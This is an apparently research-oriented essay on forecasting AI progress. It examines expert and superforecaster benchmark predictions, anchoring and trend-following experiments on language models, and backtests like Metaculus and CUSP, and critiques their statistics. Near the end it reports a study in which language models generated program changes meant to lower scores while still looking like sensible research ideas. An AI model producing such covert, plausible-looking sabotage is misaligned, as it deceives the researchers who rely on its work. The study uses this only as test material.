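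Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers posed by its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. According to Epoch AI, respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology.

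Forecasters who expected faster AI progress weren't necessarily more accurate. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario was among the most aggressive forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%.

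### The expert panel's benchmark forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which supplied the AGI dates in the previous section, also forecasts benchmarks. It began with 339 experts from universities, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The medians below are for the experts only.

| Question | Latest figure when asked | Expert median | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
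| FrontierMath | 19% | 31% by end of 2025 | about 41% |
| | | 55% by end of 2027 | 94% by September 2026 |
| | | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | about 7% | 14% by end of 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| | | 33% by end of 2030 | the same |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

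The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 wasn't bad. The typical expert saw a 25% chance of a score above 41%, and the result fell just inside the upper end of the range. The longer-range forecasts failed badly. According to Todd, the score had reached 94% by September 2026, slightly above the typical expert's 75th-percentile forecast of 93% for the end of 2030.

The panel's question used the hard problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the experts had forecast that score for 2030. (Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.) A reader replied that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the leading models before it had solved one, and together they had solved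 three. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counted the best score of any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The forecast was probably too low, but by less than the five-year difference in dates suggests.

The forecasts of time horizons show the panel's thinking more clearly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 80% success as well as 50%. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours should succeed at four out of five three-hour tasks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure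 of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast six hours and thought in October that his forecast was on track.

### A question about scenarios

Another of the panel's questions was closer to being about jumps. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The panel's paper at first presented these shares as probabilities.

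Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that progress will be ambiguous, and so gives an obvious takeoff no chance, may answer 23% because they expect 23% of colleagues to call progress rapid. Another may give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of a takeoff so obvious that everyone calls it rapid, and expect no one to call progress rapid otherwise.

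The slow scenario was also criticized. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. This was the slowest option, so people who expected a plateau had to choose it along with people who expected moderate gains. Yet the paper had described the 28% as the chance of a plateau near current levels. One of the panel's researchers replied that "best matching" also covered outcomes slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. In December 2025, the institute changed the wording to say that the percentages were expected shares of the panel. The answers are therefore very weak evidence of how likely the experts think a jump is.

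### Why the AI forecasts were too low

Superforecasters are generalists, so they might have underestimated AI progress because they didn't know the field. This fits the 2022 tournament, where experts gave the actual AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. It fits the newer panel poorly, because computer scientists and economists gave similar forecasts there, and superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than the experts did. Superforecasters also spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as experts. Lack of knowledge may have mattered in 2022, but it can't explain why specialists missed in 2025 and 2026.

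Some forecasters seem to have gone back to an older, slower trend. A rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December is one doubling every seven months, the pace METR originally found for its 50% horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes doing this deliberately. In January 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra, who had come third of 421 in the AI Digest survey, saw signs of a faster recent trend but wasn't sure of it, so she raised her median only to 24 hours. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

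The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contain few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Forecasters could also reasonably have expected doubling to slow once time horizons passed 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

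The panel's longer-range forecasts imply slower progress than even the old trend. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

FrontierMath shows the same pattern and also provides a test of Todd's explanation that forecasters extend raw scores in a straight line when they should use log-odds. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those points gives 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027. The experts' median forecasts were 31% and 55%, and the 2027 forecast was far below even the straight line. Extending the same two points in log-odds gives about 77% for the end of 2025, nearly twice the actual score, and 98% for September 2026, close to the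 actual 94%. The choice of scale matters, but the experts' main error on the longer forecasts was expecting progress to slow.

Their written reasons support this. Those with low forecasts commonly thought that AI had passed the fastest part of an S-shaped curve. Some thought good mathematical training data was too scarce, and one mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Others doubted that companies would bother to improve their models' scores on FrontierMath. Experts with high forecasts pointed to the short history of reasoning models and to earlier benchmarks on which scores had risen from low to near the maximum within three years.

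Superforecasters are sometimes willing to extrapolate exponential growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel member forecasts that self-driving cars will provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, roughly doubling each year. He adds that one flat year, for example after an accident, would change the forecast dramatically. Allowing for such setbacks makes sense, but a forecaster who doesn't also allow for unexpectedly fast growth will forecast too low on average.

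Out-of-date starting figures explain much of the error over short periods. The panel's FrontierMath question listed 19% as the best score, but a new model reached 29% in August 2025. Experts had expected a gain of 12 points by December. The same gain from 29% would have given 41%, almost exactly the actual result. The AI Digest respondents answered months earlier but could see a score of 24%, and they forecast 40%.

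A wrong baseline can hide an overestimate of growth. The panel asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, and showed respondents a baseline of 2%. A later version of the same research implied that the share was about 4.1% in November 2024. According to Todd, most panellists expected 4% at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was too low, but they had expected the share to double, and it rose by only about 40%.

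Chance could explain part of the record, because these questions overlap so much. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all improved because of reasoning models from the same few companies. Older records add few cases. Of the 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, only 69 had clear answers four years later (Open Philanthropy, 2023). If the misses since 2021 amount to two independent surprises, one from large language models in 2022 and one from reasoning models since late 2024, an unbiased forecaster would have had a one in four chance of being too low both times.

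The misses are so large that luck is a less convincing explanation, since results in the far tail should be rare even when they come in clusters. But most of the recent misses concern the pace of progress rather than sudden jumps. Claude Mythos doubled the 80% time horizon in one step, which equals seven months of progress on the old trend. That is a large gain for a single model but far short of several years. MATH in 2022 is the only resolved benchmark in these records where one model clearly delivered years of expected progress at once.

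## Experiments on anchoring and trend-following in language models

Human forecasters of AI progress seem to have stayed close to out-of-date figures and to older, slower trends. Tournament records can't easily show whether language models do the same, because the questions differ in many ways. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one feature of a prompt and measuring how much the model's estimate changes.

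In a 1974 anchoring experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people an arbitrary number, either 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. The anchoring index divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors, which here gives 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

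Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, ran similar tests on six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, using five new questions in case the models had memorised the original. The study calculated the probability each model gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and took the average. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across models was 7.2 points, an index of about 0.13. These models are years old and tiny by current standards, so the figure is a poor guide to today's AI forecasters.

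### Random numbers and reliable sources

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026) tested newer models for anchoring. The models estimated 50 factual quantities after seeing the true value either multiplied or divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed this number to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. The last column below comes from a small trial run without anchors.

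| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable source" | Answers already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 15% |

Random numbers barely changed the estimates of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. But when the number was attributed to a "reliable source", the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 shifted nearly half as much as the anchor did. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so GPT-6.1 Sol's index of 0.43 means that its estimates were about 42% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. The results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too noisy to interpret. For example, the 95% interval for Qwen3-8B's random-number index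 runs from −0.2 to 2.2.

GPT-6.1 Sol probably gave up some answers that it already knew to follow the anchor. Following a reliable source is sensible for someone who doesn't know the answer, but the model had known 80% of the answers in the trial run. If it had copied the anchor only on the other 20%, its index would have been about 0.2. This inference is tentative because the trial had only ten questions.

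Anchoring depends heavily on a model's knowledge of the subject. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The human figure is about 0.49. Repeating the anchor isn't clearly a mistake when a quantity is invented, because the model has no other information. Forecasting a benchmark score falls between these two cases, since the forecaster knows the past scores but not the result. The study did not test such partial knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and follow one when they are right but unsure.

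The evidence on whether reasoning models anchor less is mixed. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found the least anchoring in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, although the effect didn't disappear. Most of the models tested anchored at least as strongly as people do. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that anchors consistently shifted the answers of the stronger GPT models of its time, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor solved the problem. The 2026 results suggest that the best models have since learned to ignore arbitrary numbers, at least on questions they can mostly answer. An AI forecaster is more likely to go wrong by relying on a credible but outdated source than by anchoring on an arbitrary number.

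### When an anchor helps

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) describes a test closer to real forecasting, in which language models forecast earnings per share from company filings, with or without seeing the consensus of professional analysts. Seeing the consensus raised the share of forecasts that fell within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%. It also made the forecasts less accurate predictions of the earnings that companies later reported.

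Other anchors have improved estimates. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) used language models to estimate market volatility after European Central Bank press conferences. Adding past values to the prompt largely removed the bias in the estimates. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), models predicted whether particular words would come up in earnings calls. Their probabilities were better calibrated when the prompt presented the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate.

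Past values probably helped with volatility because they showed the models what a normal figure looks like. The analysts' consensus seems to have displaced some of what the models had learned from the filings. An AI forecaster asked about AI progress will often find both kinds of number, such as a benchmark's past scores and an expert panel's median forecast. Expert medians have often been too low for AI benchmarks, so a forecaster that stays close to them will often be too low as well.

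### Labels, defaults and advice

Differences in prompt wording could explain why one earlier study found that language models prefer change and another found that they prefer the status quo. Many prompts that describe an option as the existing one also contain clues about its quality. For example, a model may infer that a hospital's scheduling system works well if the prompt mentions that it has been in use for ten years, but infer the opposite if the prompt adds that the director has asked for alternatives. The model would be responding to evidence in both cases, even though the first response looks like status quo bias and the second like a bias toward change.

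*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* separates these influences. For each of 32 everyday decisions, about things like software settings and insurance add-ons, the same six model configurations gave the probability that one of two options was better for the person concerned. Some prompts labelled an option as the status quo, and some described it as a preset default. Both kinds of prompt stated that the option had been chosen at random and that switching was free. Other prompts stated that an independent adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended the option.

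Moving the status quo label from one option to the other changed the average probability by less than two points in every model. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the 95% intervals rule out a label effect of more than about two points in either direction. Moving the default had a similarly small effect, but moving the adviser's recommendation changed the probability by 50 to 72 points. These results fit the idea that implied endorsement caused the earlier results, although the earlier studies also used different models and tasks.

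Even a clear preference for existing options would be weak evidence about forecasts, because preferring an option is different from believing that an event is likely. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, and ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences, including irrational ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions about beliefs and mostly human-like, irrational answers to five of the six about preferences.

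### How long models expect a change to last

Bini and colleagues also tested how models extend a series of numbers. They generated each series from the rule

x(t) = μ + ρ·x(t − 1) + ε,

where μ was 0 and ε was a random, bell-shaped shock with a standard deviation of 20. The number ρ is the persistence of the series. At ρ = 0, each value is unrelated to the last, so the best forecast is the long-run average of 0. At ρ = 1, shocks never fade and the best forecast is the latest value, which is a persistence forecast. At ρ = 0.6, a value of 50 should on average be followed by 30.

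The models saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next ones. They repeated this four times, with one more value on the chart each time. The researchers used six values of ρ from 0 to 1 and 100 series for each. To find the persistence that a model assumed, they fitted the regression

forecast of x(t + s) = c + r^s·x(t) + error,

where s is the number of steps ahead, c is a constant and r is the assumed persistence. For forecasts one step ahead, r is just the slope. If a model's forecasts rise by nine points whenever the latest value is ten points higher, r is 0.9.

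A model that uses a persistence of 0.9 when the true value is 0.6 will forecast 45 for the step after a value of 50, instead of 30. Five steps ahead it forecasts about 30, when the shock should have faded to about 4. A model that uses a persistence of 0.3 forecasts 15 for the next step, so its forecasts return to the series' average too quickly.

The three large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came close to the true persistence when forecasting one step ahead. The three that the study classed as smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated persistence, as people do, especially when the true value was low. The large models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them the form of the equation made their one-step forecasts worse, although it had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

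Some overestimation may be reasonable. The study compares each model with a forecaster who knows the true ρ, but a model can't determine ρ exactly from 40 values. When ρ is 0, an estimate from 40 values is typically off by about 0.16. Many real series, such as prices and populations, are highly persistent, so a forecaster used to them has a reason to expect a higher ρ.

Overestimating persistence could make a forecast of AI progress too high or too low, depending on whether the forecaster is thinking about the pace of progress or the level of capability. Suppose that AI normally gains one unit of capability a year but gained two last year. A forecaster who assumes that the pace has a persistence of 0.2 expects 1.2 units next year, while one who assumes 0.8 expects 1.8. Overestimating the persistence of the pace would therefore have raised forecasts after the speed-up of 2024. The human experts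 who went back to an older trend made the opposite error. But a forecaster who overestimates the persistence of the level will expect scores to stay near where they are, which is too low if scores are rising.

The experiment also doesn't test how models treat jumps. Its shocks were drawn from a bell curve, so a sudden gain worth several years of progress practically never occurred. The models gave single numbers instead of ranges, so their forecasts don't show how much probability they would give to a jump.

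### Changing the prompt

If a model's habits come partly from its instructions, better instructions might correct them. Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B), using 100 yes/no questions about events in late 2024. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and each of the others changed or added an instruction. The table shows the most relevant prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

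| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Think of frequencies in similar cases | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Warning against anchoring | 44.1% | 11.9 points | +0.001 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

The small gains from the two base-rate prompts were statistically significant only in a simple analysis that ignored differences between questions and models. The warning against anchoring left accuracy unchanged and kept forecasts closer to 50% than any other prompt did. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, made the forecasts more extreme and clearly worse.

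A second study added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and combined several instructions in one prompt. No combination reliably improved accuracy. Combining the two base-rate instructions lowered the average forecast to 38.4% but improved the Brier score by only 0.004. The lower average hints that asking for base rates pulls models toward the status quo, since "yes" often meant a change, such as the company X declaring bankruptcy. But other questions asked whether an interest rate or a temperature would be higher a week later, where "no" isn't the status quo.

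An average over such questions could also hide harm to forecasts of jumps. Suppose a base-rate prompt led a model to give jumps a 2% chance instead of the correct 10%. If one question in ten were about a jump, this error would worsen the average score by about 0.0006, which would be hard to notice next to an overall improvement of 0.011. The prompt would appear to help even though it had made the model worse at the questions that matter most to someone planning for abrupt progress.

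Instructions about bias can also backfire. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of common human errors in decisions about risk and told the models to avoid them. Rational answers to three questions about gambles fell by about 29%. A single sentence telling the models to think as rational investors worked better, but it raised rational answers to questions about beliefs by only 3.3%.

Current models have little trouble with the arithmetic of base rates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* includes problems in which, say, a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive then has an 8.3% chance of having the condition. All six model configurations were almost exactly right on such problems, with average errors below 0.03 percentage points.

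In a later test, four models with no built-in reasoning were off by an average of 5.1 points when they answered directly, and by 0.8 points when the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic. When the prompt asked for several weighted estimates instead, the error rose to 10.5 points. Questions about AI progress are harder because they don't supply the numbers, so the forecaster has to choose the reference class and judge how strongly a piece of news points to a jump.

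### From one prompt to a forecasting system

These experiments show that a credible number can pull a current model's estimate toward it, and that some older models expect recent values to last longer than they do. It is unclear whether either tendency drives forecasts of AI progress, because most of the models tested answered from a single prompt, without searching or combining several runs.

Search could weaken anchoring by turning up the latest benchmark scores, or strengthen it by turning up old expert forecasts. If GPT-6.1 Sol's index of 0.43 also applied to forecasts, finding a source that predicts a score of 40% rather than 60% would lower the model's own forecast by about 16%, for example from 60% to 50%.

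Averaging many runs of the model helps only if the runs make different errors. If one run finds an estimate that is too high and another finds one that is too low, the errors partly cancel. If all of them find the same outdated forecast, the average is as wrong as a single run.

Giving a model more information can also have effects unrelated to the status quo. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models news and market prices with each question. Most models' forecasts stayed close to the market prices but were lower for outcomes priced as almost certain, another case of hedging toward 50%.

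A more direct test would ask a complete AI forecaster, with its search tools and repeated runs, to predict a future benchmark score. Researchers could change a single page in the search results to give either a current score or one from a year earlier, and compare the forecasts over dozens of runs. They could then add a report of a new training method and check whether the top of the forecast range rises, even if the median doesn't change.

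## Backtests on past events and scientific advances

Backtests can show whether a model's forecasts of real events are biased in one direction, which experiments with single prompts can't. Two backtests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that language models gave too much probability to "yes" on ordinary forecasting questions, which suggests that they expect too much change. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* suggests that they expect too little, because it found that models predicted scientific advances would come later than they did.

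### Too much "yes" on Metaculus

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, with answers from 2019 to 2025. The models were given each question and its background, and had to reply with only a probability, without searching. On average, GPT-4o's probability of "yes" was 12 percentage points too high, Claude's was 7 points too high and Gemini's was 14. On the 24 technology questions, the three models' average was 25 points too high.

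A simple bias toward no change should produce the opposite pattern, but only if "yes" means change, and the study did not sort its questions by whether it did. "Yes" means change on "Will the US government resume collecting student loan payments in 2025?", but on "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" it meant that nothing would happen for years (both examples come from Paleka and colleagues).

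Hedging toward 50% could also explain the whole effect, since most Metaculus questions resolve "no". If a model's forecasts should average 30% but it moves each one halfway to 50%, they will average 40%, ten points too high. The same model would give a change that is 90% likely only a 70% chance, so it is not biased for or against change.

Some of the answers had probably leaked, since the models were newer than most of the questions. On 27% of the questions, all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%, which the study treats as a sign of a leak, although this rule also flags questions that were just easy. If the errors on those questions were close to zero, the overstatement on the rest would be about 10 to 19 points.

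The models also couldn't look anything up, while members of the Metaculus crowd could follow the news. The crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models. An AI forecaster with search tools might have a different bias as well as a better score.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the study concludes from this that they work almost like a single forecaster. But part of that correlation arises automatically, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose 30% of questions resolve "yes" and two models give independent random forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and each model's forecasts have a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. The two models' errors then have a correlation of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84.

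All three models overstated the probability of "yes", which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. Because their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging would also remove only about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

### Four questions about each advance

The study of scientific advances introduced a test called CUSP, which covers 4,760 results from between January 2024 and March 2026. The results come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, lists of popular AI papers, and benchmark leaderboards. About half are in biology or AI.

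Six models answered up to four kinds of question about each result. One result, from December 2025, concerned compounds that act on the same receptor as morphine. In mice, they strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without increasing fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. The four questions were roughly these:

- Would a method show this by December 2025? GPT-5.4 answered "no", because so new and narrow a finding had a low base rate.
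- Which of four approaches would achieve it? GPT-5.4 picked a wrong one.
- How could someone solve the problem? Each model proposed a method, and another model graded the proposals out of ten.
- When would the finding appear? GPT-5.4 answered November 2029, almost four years too late.

Models did best at picking the approach. GPT-5.4 answered 79% of these questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Its own proposals averaged only about 5 out of 10, and no other model did better.

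The yes/no questions came in two versions. For example, a 2025 paper described a thin film that blocks electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels at a thickness of one micrometre. One version used the real figures, so the correct answer was "yes", and the other changed the 70 to 75, so the correct answer was "no". With both versions weighted equally, each of the six models was right between 47% and 52% of the time, about as often as someone guessing.

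| Model | Answered "yes" to real advances | Answered "yes" to altered ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% |

This mainly shows that the models couldn't tell real claims from slightly altered ones. Even an excellent forecaster would give nearly the same probability to 70 decibels as to 75, and a forecaster who gives the same answer to both versions is right half the time. CUSP also counts an altered claim as false if the original paper's abstract doesn't support it, even if another team achieved it.

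The models have no common leaning toward the status quo. Llama 3.3 almost always expected success, while GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B usually expected failure.

The two backtests can both be right, because a model with the same beliefs can appear to predict too much change on one test and too little on the other. GPT-4o overestimated the chance of "yes" on Metaculus, yet it answered "no" to four out of five real advances in CUSP. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to events that happen 30% of the time. Its probabilities are ten points too high, but it will choose "no" every time if it has to answer "yes" or "no".

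### Why a perfect forecaster would look late

The models' date predictions look like more direct evidence of status quo bias. All six typically predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 4 months for Llama 3.3, 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o.

However, CUSP includes an advance only if it had happened by March 2026. Suppose that in January 2024 there were 1,000 possible advances, each with a 10% chance of happening per year. A perfect forecaster would give each a median wait of log 0.5/log 0.9, or about 6.6 years.

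| Possible advances | Number | Median actual wait | A forecast of 6.6 years looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened by March 2026 (in the test) | 211 | 1.1 years | 5.5 years too late |
| Had not happened by then (left out) | 789 | 8.8 years | 2.2 years too early |
| All | 1,000 | 6.6 years | correct |

For every advance in the test, the perfect forecaster's predicted date is at least four years too late. The test omits the advances that would balance these errors. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation of a calibrated forecaster, even when the set of forecasts is complete. Leaving out most of the outcomes, as this test does, biases it further.

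The problem is especially severe for GPT-5.4. Its knowledge cutoff is August 2025, and all the advances after that came within about seven months, so a forecast for one of them could easily be years too late but not years too early.

If those advances typically came three or four months after the cutoff, an error of 6.5 months puts GPT-5.4's typical predicted date about ten months after the cutoff. That is the correct median wait for an advance with a 56% chance of happening per year. Many findings in CUSP are so specific that their real chances were probably lower than that. GPT-5.4's dates may therefore even have been too early for the full set of advances that could have happened.

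The same selection affects the other results on timing. CUSP scores a predicted date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact date scores 1 and a date ten months off scores 0.37. Predicted dates clustered on a few months, and Llama 3.3 answered mid-2025 especially often. Llama 3.3 had the best timing score, 0.50, probably because mid-2025 is well inside the period that the test covers.

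Always guessing the average date of the advances after GPT-5.4's cutoff would have scored 0.86, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.27. Nobody could have known that date in advance, though the study takes the gap as a sign of the models' weakness.

Timing scores averaged 0.46 for AI, higher than for any other main field, compared with 0.29 for medicine and 0.19 for chemistry. The models may be better at forecasting advances in AI than in chemistry. But a model that predicted every AI advance would come soon would also score well, because the test includes only advances that did come soon.

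### Evidence that avoids the problem

Advances from before a model's cutoff provide a fairer test, because the model could have learned about them in training. In a sample of 500 CUSP results, GPT-5.4 scored 0.28 when dating advances from before its cutoff, and 0.72 with a search tool limited to the same period. The questions leave out the names of new methods and systems, so GPT-5.4 apparently often failed to recognise an advance that had already happened. An AI forecaster with this weakness could mistake a recent jump for one that hasn't happened yet.

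For advances after the cutoff, the same limited search raised GPT-5.4's score only from 0.24 to 0.31, while an unlimited search raised it to 0.75. The CUSP study calls the difference between 0.31 and 0.75 a "forecasting gap", but even a perfect forecaster would score higher with an unlimited search, because it could look up the answer.

CUSP also contains questions about the future. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and the six models predicted when the best score would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, sooner than any of the six had predicted.

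Here the models predicted too late a date on a question whose answer nobody knew yet. But an unbiased forecaster's median date is too late half the time, and models with similar errors may provide little more than one independent observation. Questions about when something will happen are also answered soonest where progress is fastest, so the first few results from any set of them will make forecasts look too late.

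Forecasts for a fixed date avoid this problem because they resolve on the same date however fast progress is. In April 2026, when the best score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam was 64.7%, the models also predicted the best score for October. Their predictions ranged from 68% to 75%, with a median of 71%. Comparing them with October's actual best score would be a fairer test than the OSWorld question, but still only one case.

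On another benchmark, the programming test Aider Polyglot, GPT-5.4 expected too much progress. Asked whether any system would reach 90% by June 2025, GPT-5.4 with unlimited search found scores of about 85% and wrongly answered "yes" because progress was so fast.

The CUSP study also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI advances, using the same evidence for both.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
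| Whether the advance would happen | 73% | 52.5% |
| Which approach would achieve it | 67% | 40% |
| When it would happen (timing score) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The gap in the yes/no answers is so large that it is unlikely to be luck. But the people took part after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any question where they thought they recognised the result, but they still knew roughly how AI had developed after October 2023, when GPT-4o's knowledge ended. The comparison also included no newer model, so it can't show whether people still do better than AI models.

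### Predicting machine-learning experiments

AI progress depends partly on which experiments work, so a forecaster who could predict their results might foresee some advances. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested whether language models can make such predictions, using eight old data-science competitions with tasks such as identifying dog breeds in photos and estimating taxi fares. Language models proposed 288 changes to working programs. Half were meant to improve the program's score and half to lower it while still looking like sensible research ideas.

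The researchers then gave five models the program, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. After excluding failures, the researchers had 269 results. They measured each change in score in units of the typical spread of results on that task.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When they fitted a line to predicted against actual changes, the slope for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so an actual improvement of 2 units corresponded to a predicted improvement of only about 1.2.

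This method sorts forecasts by outcome, which makes even an ideal forecaster look too cautious. Suppose the actual change A is the sum of a part F that the forecaster can foresee and a part that nobody can. An ideal forecast is then F, and the slope is

Cov(F, A)/Var(A) = Var(F)/Var(A) = R²,

where R² is the share of the variation in results that the forecast explains. The slope is below 1 whenever some of the result is unpredictable. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, for example, the ideal forecaster's slope is only one third.

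Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49 and a slope of 0.61. An ideal forecaster with the same R² would have a slope of 0.49, so Opus's predicted changes were too large. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change for each unit of predicted change, which was about 0.80 for Opus and would be 1 for an ideal forecaster.

| Model | R² | Slope when sorted by outcome | Actual change per unit predicted | Right direction |
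|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

When Opus predicted an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 units. By this measure, all five models predicted too much change, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

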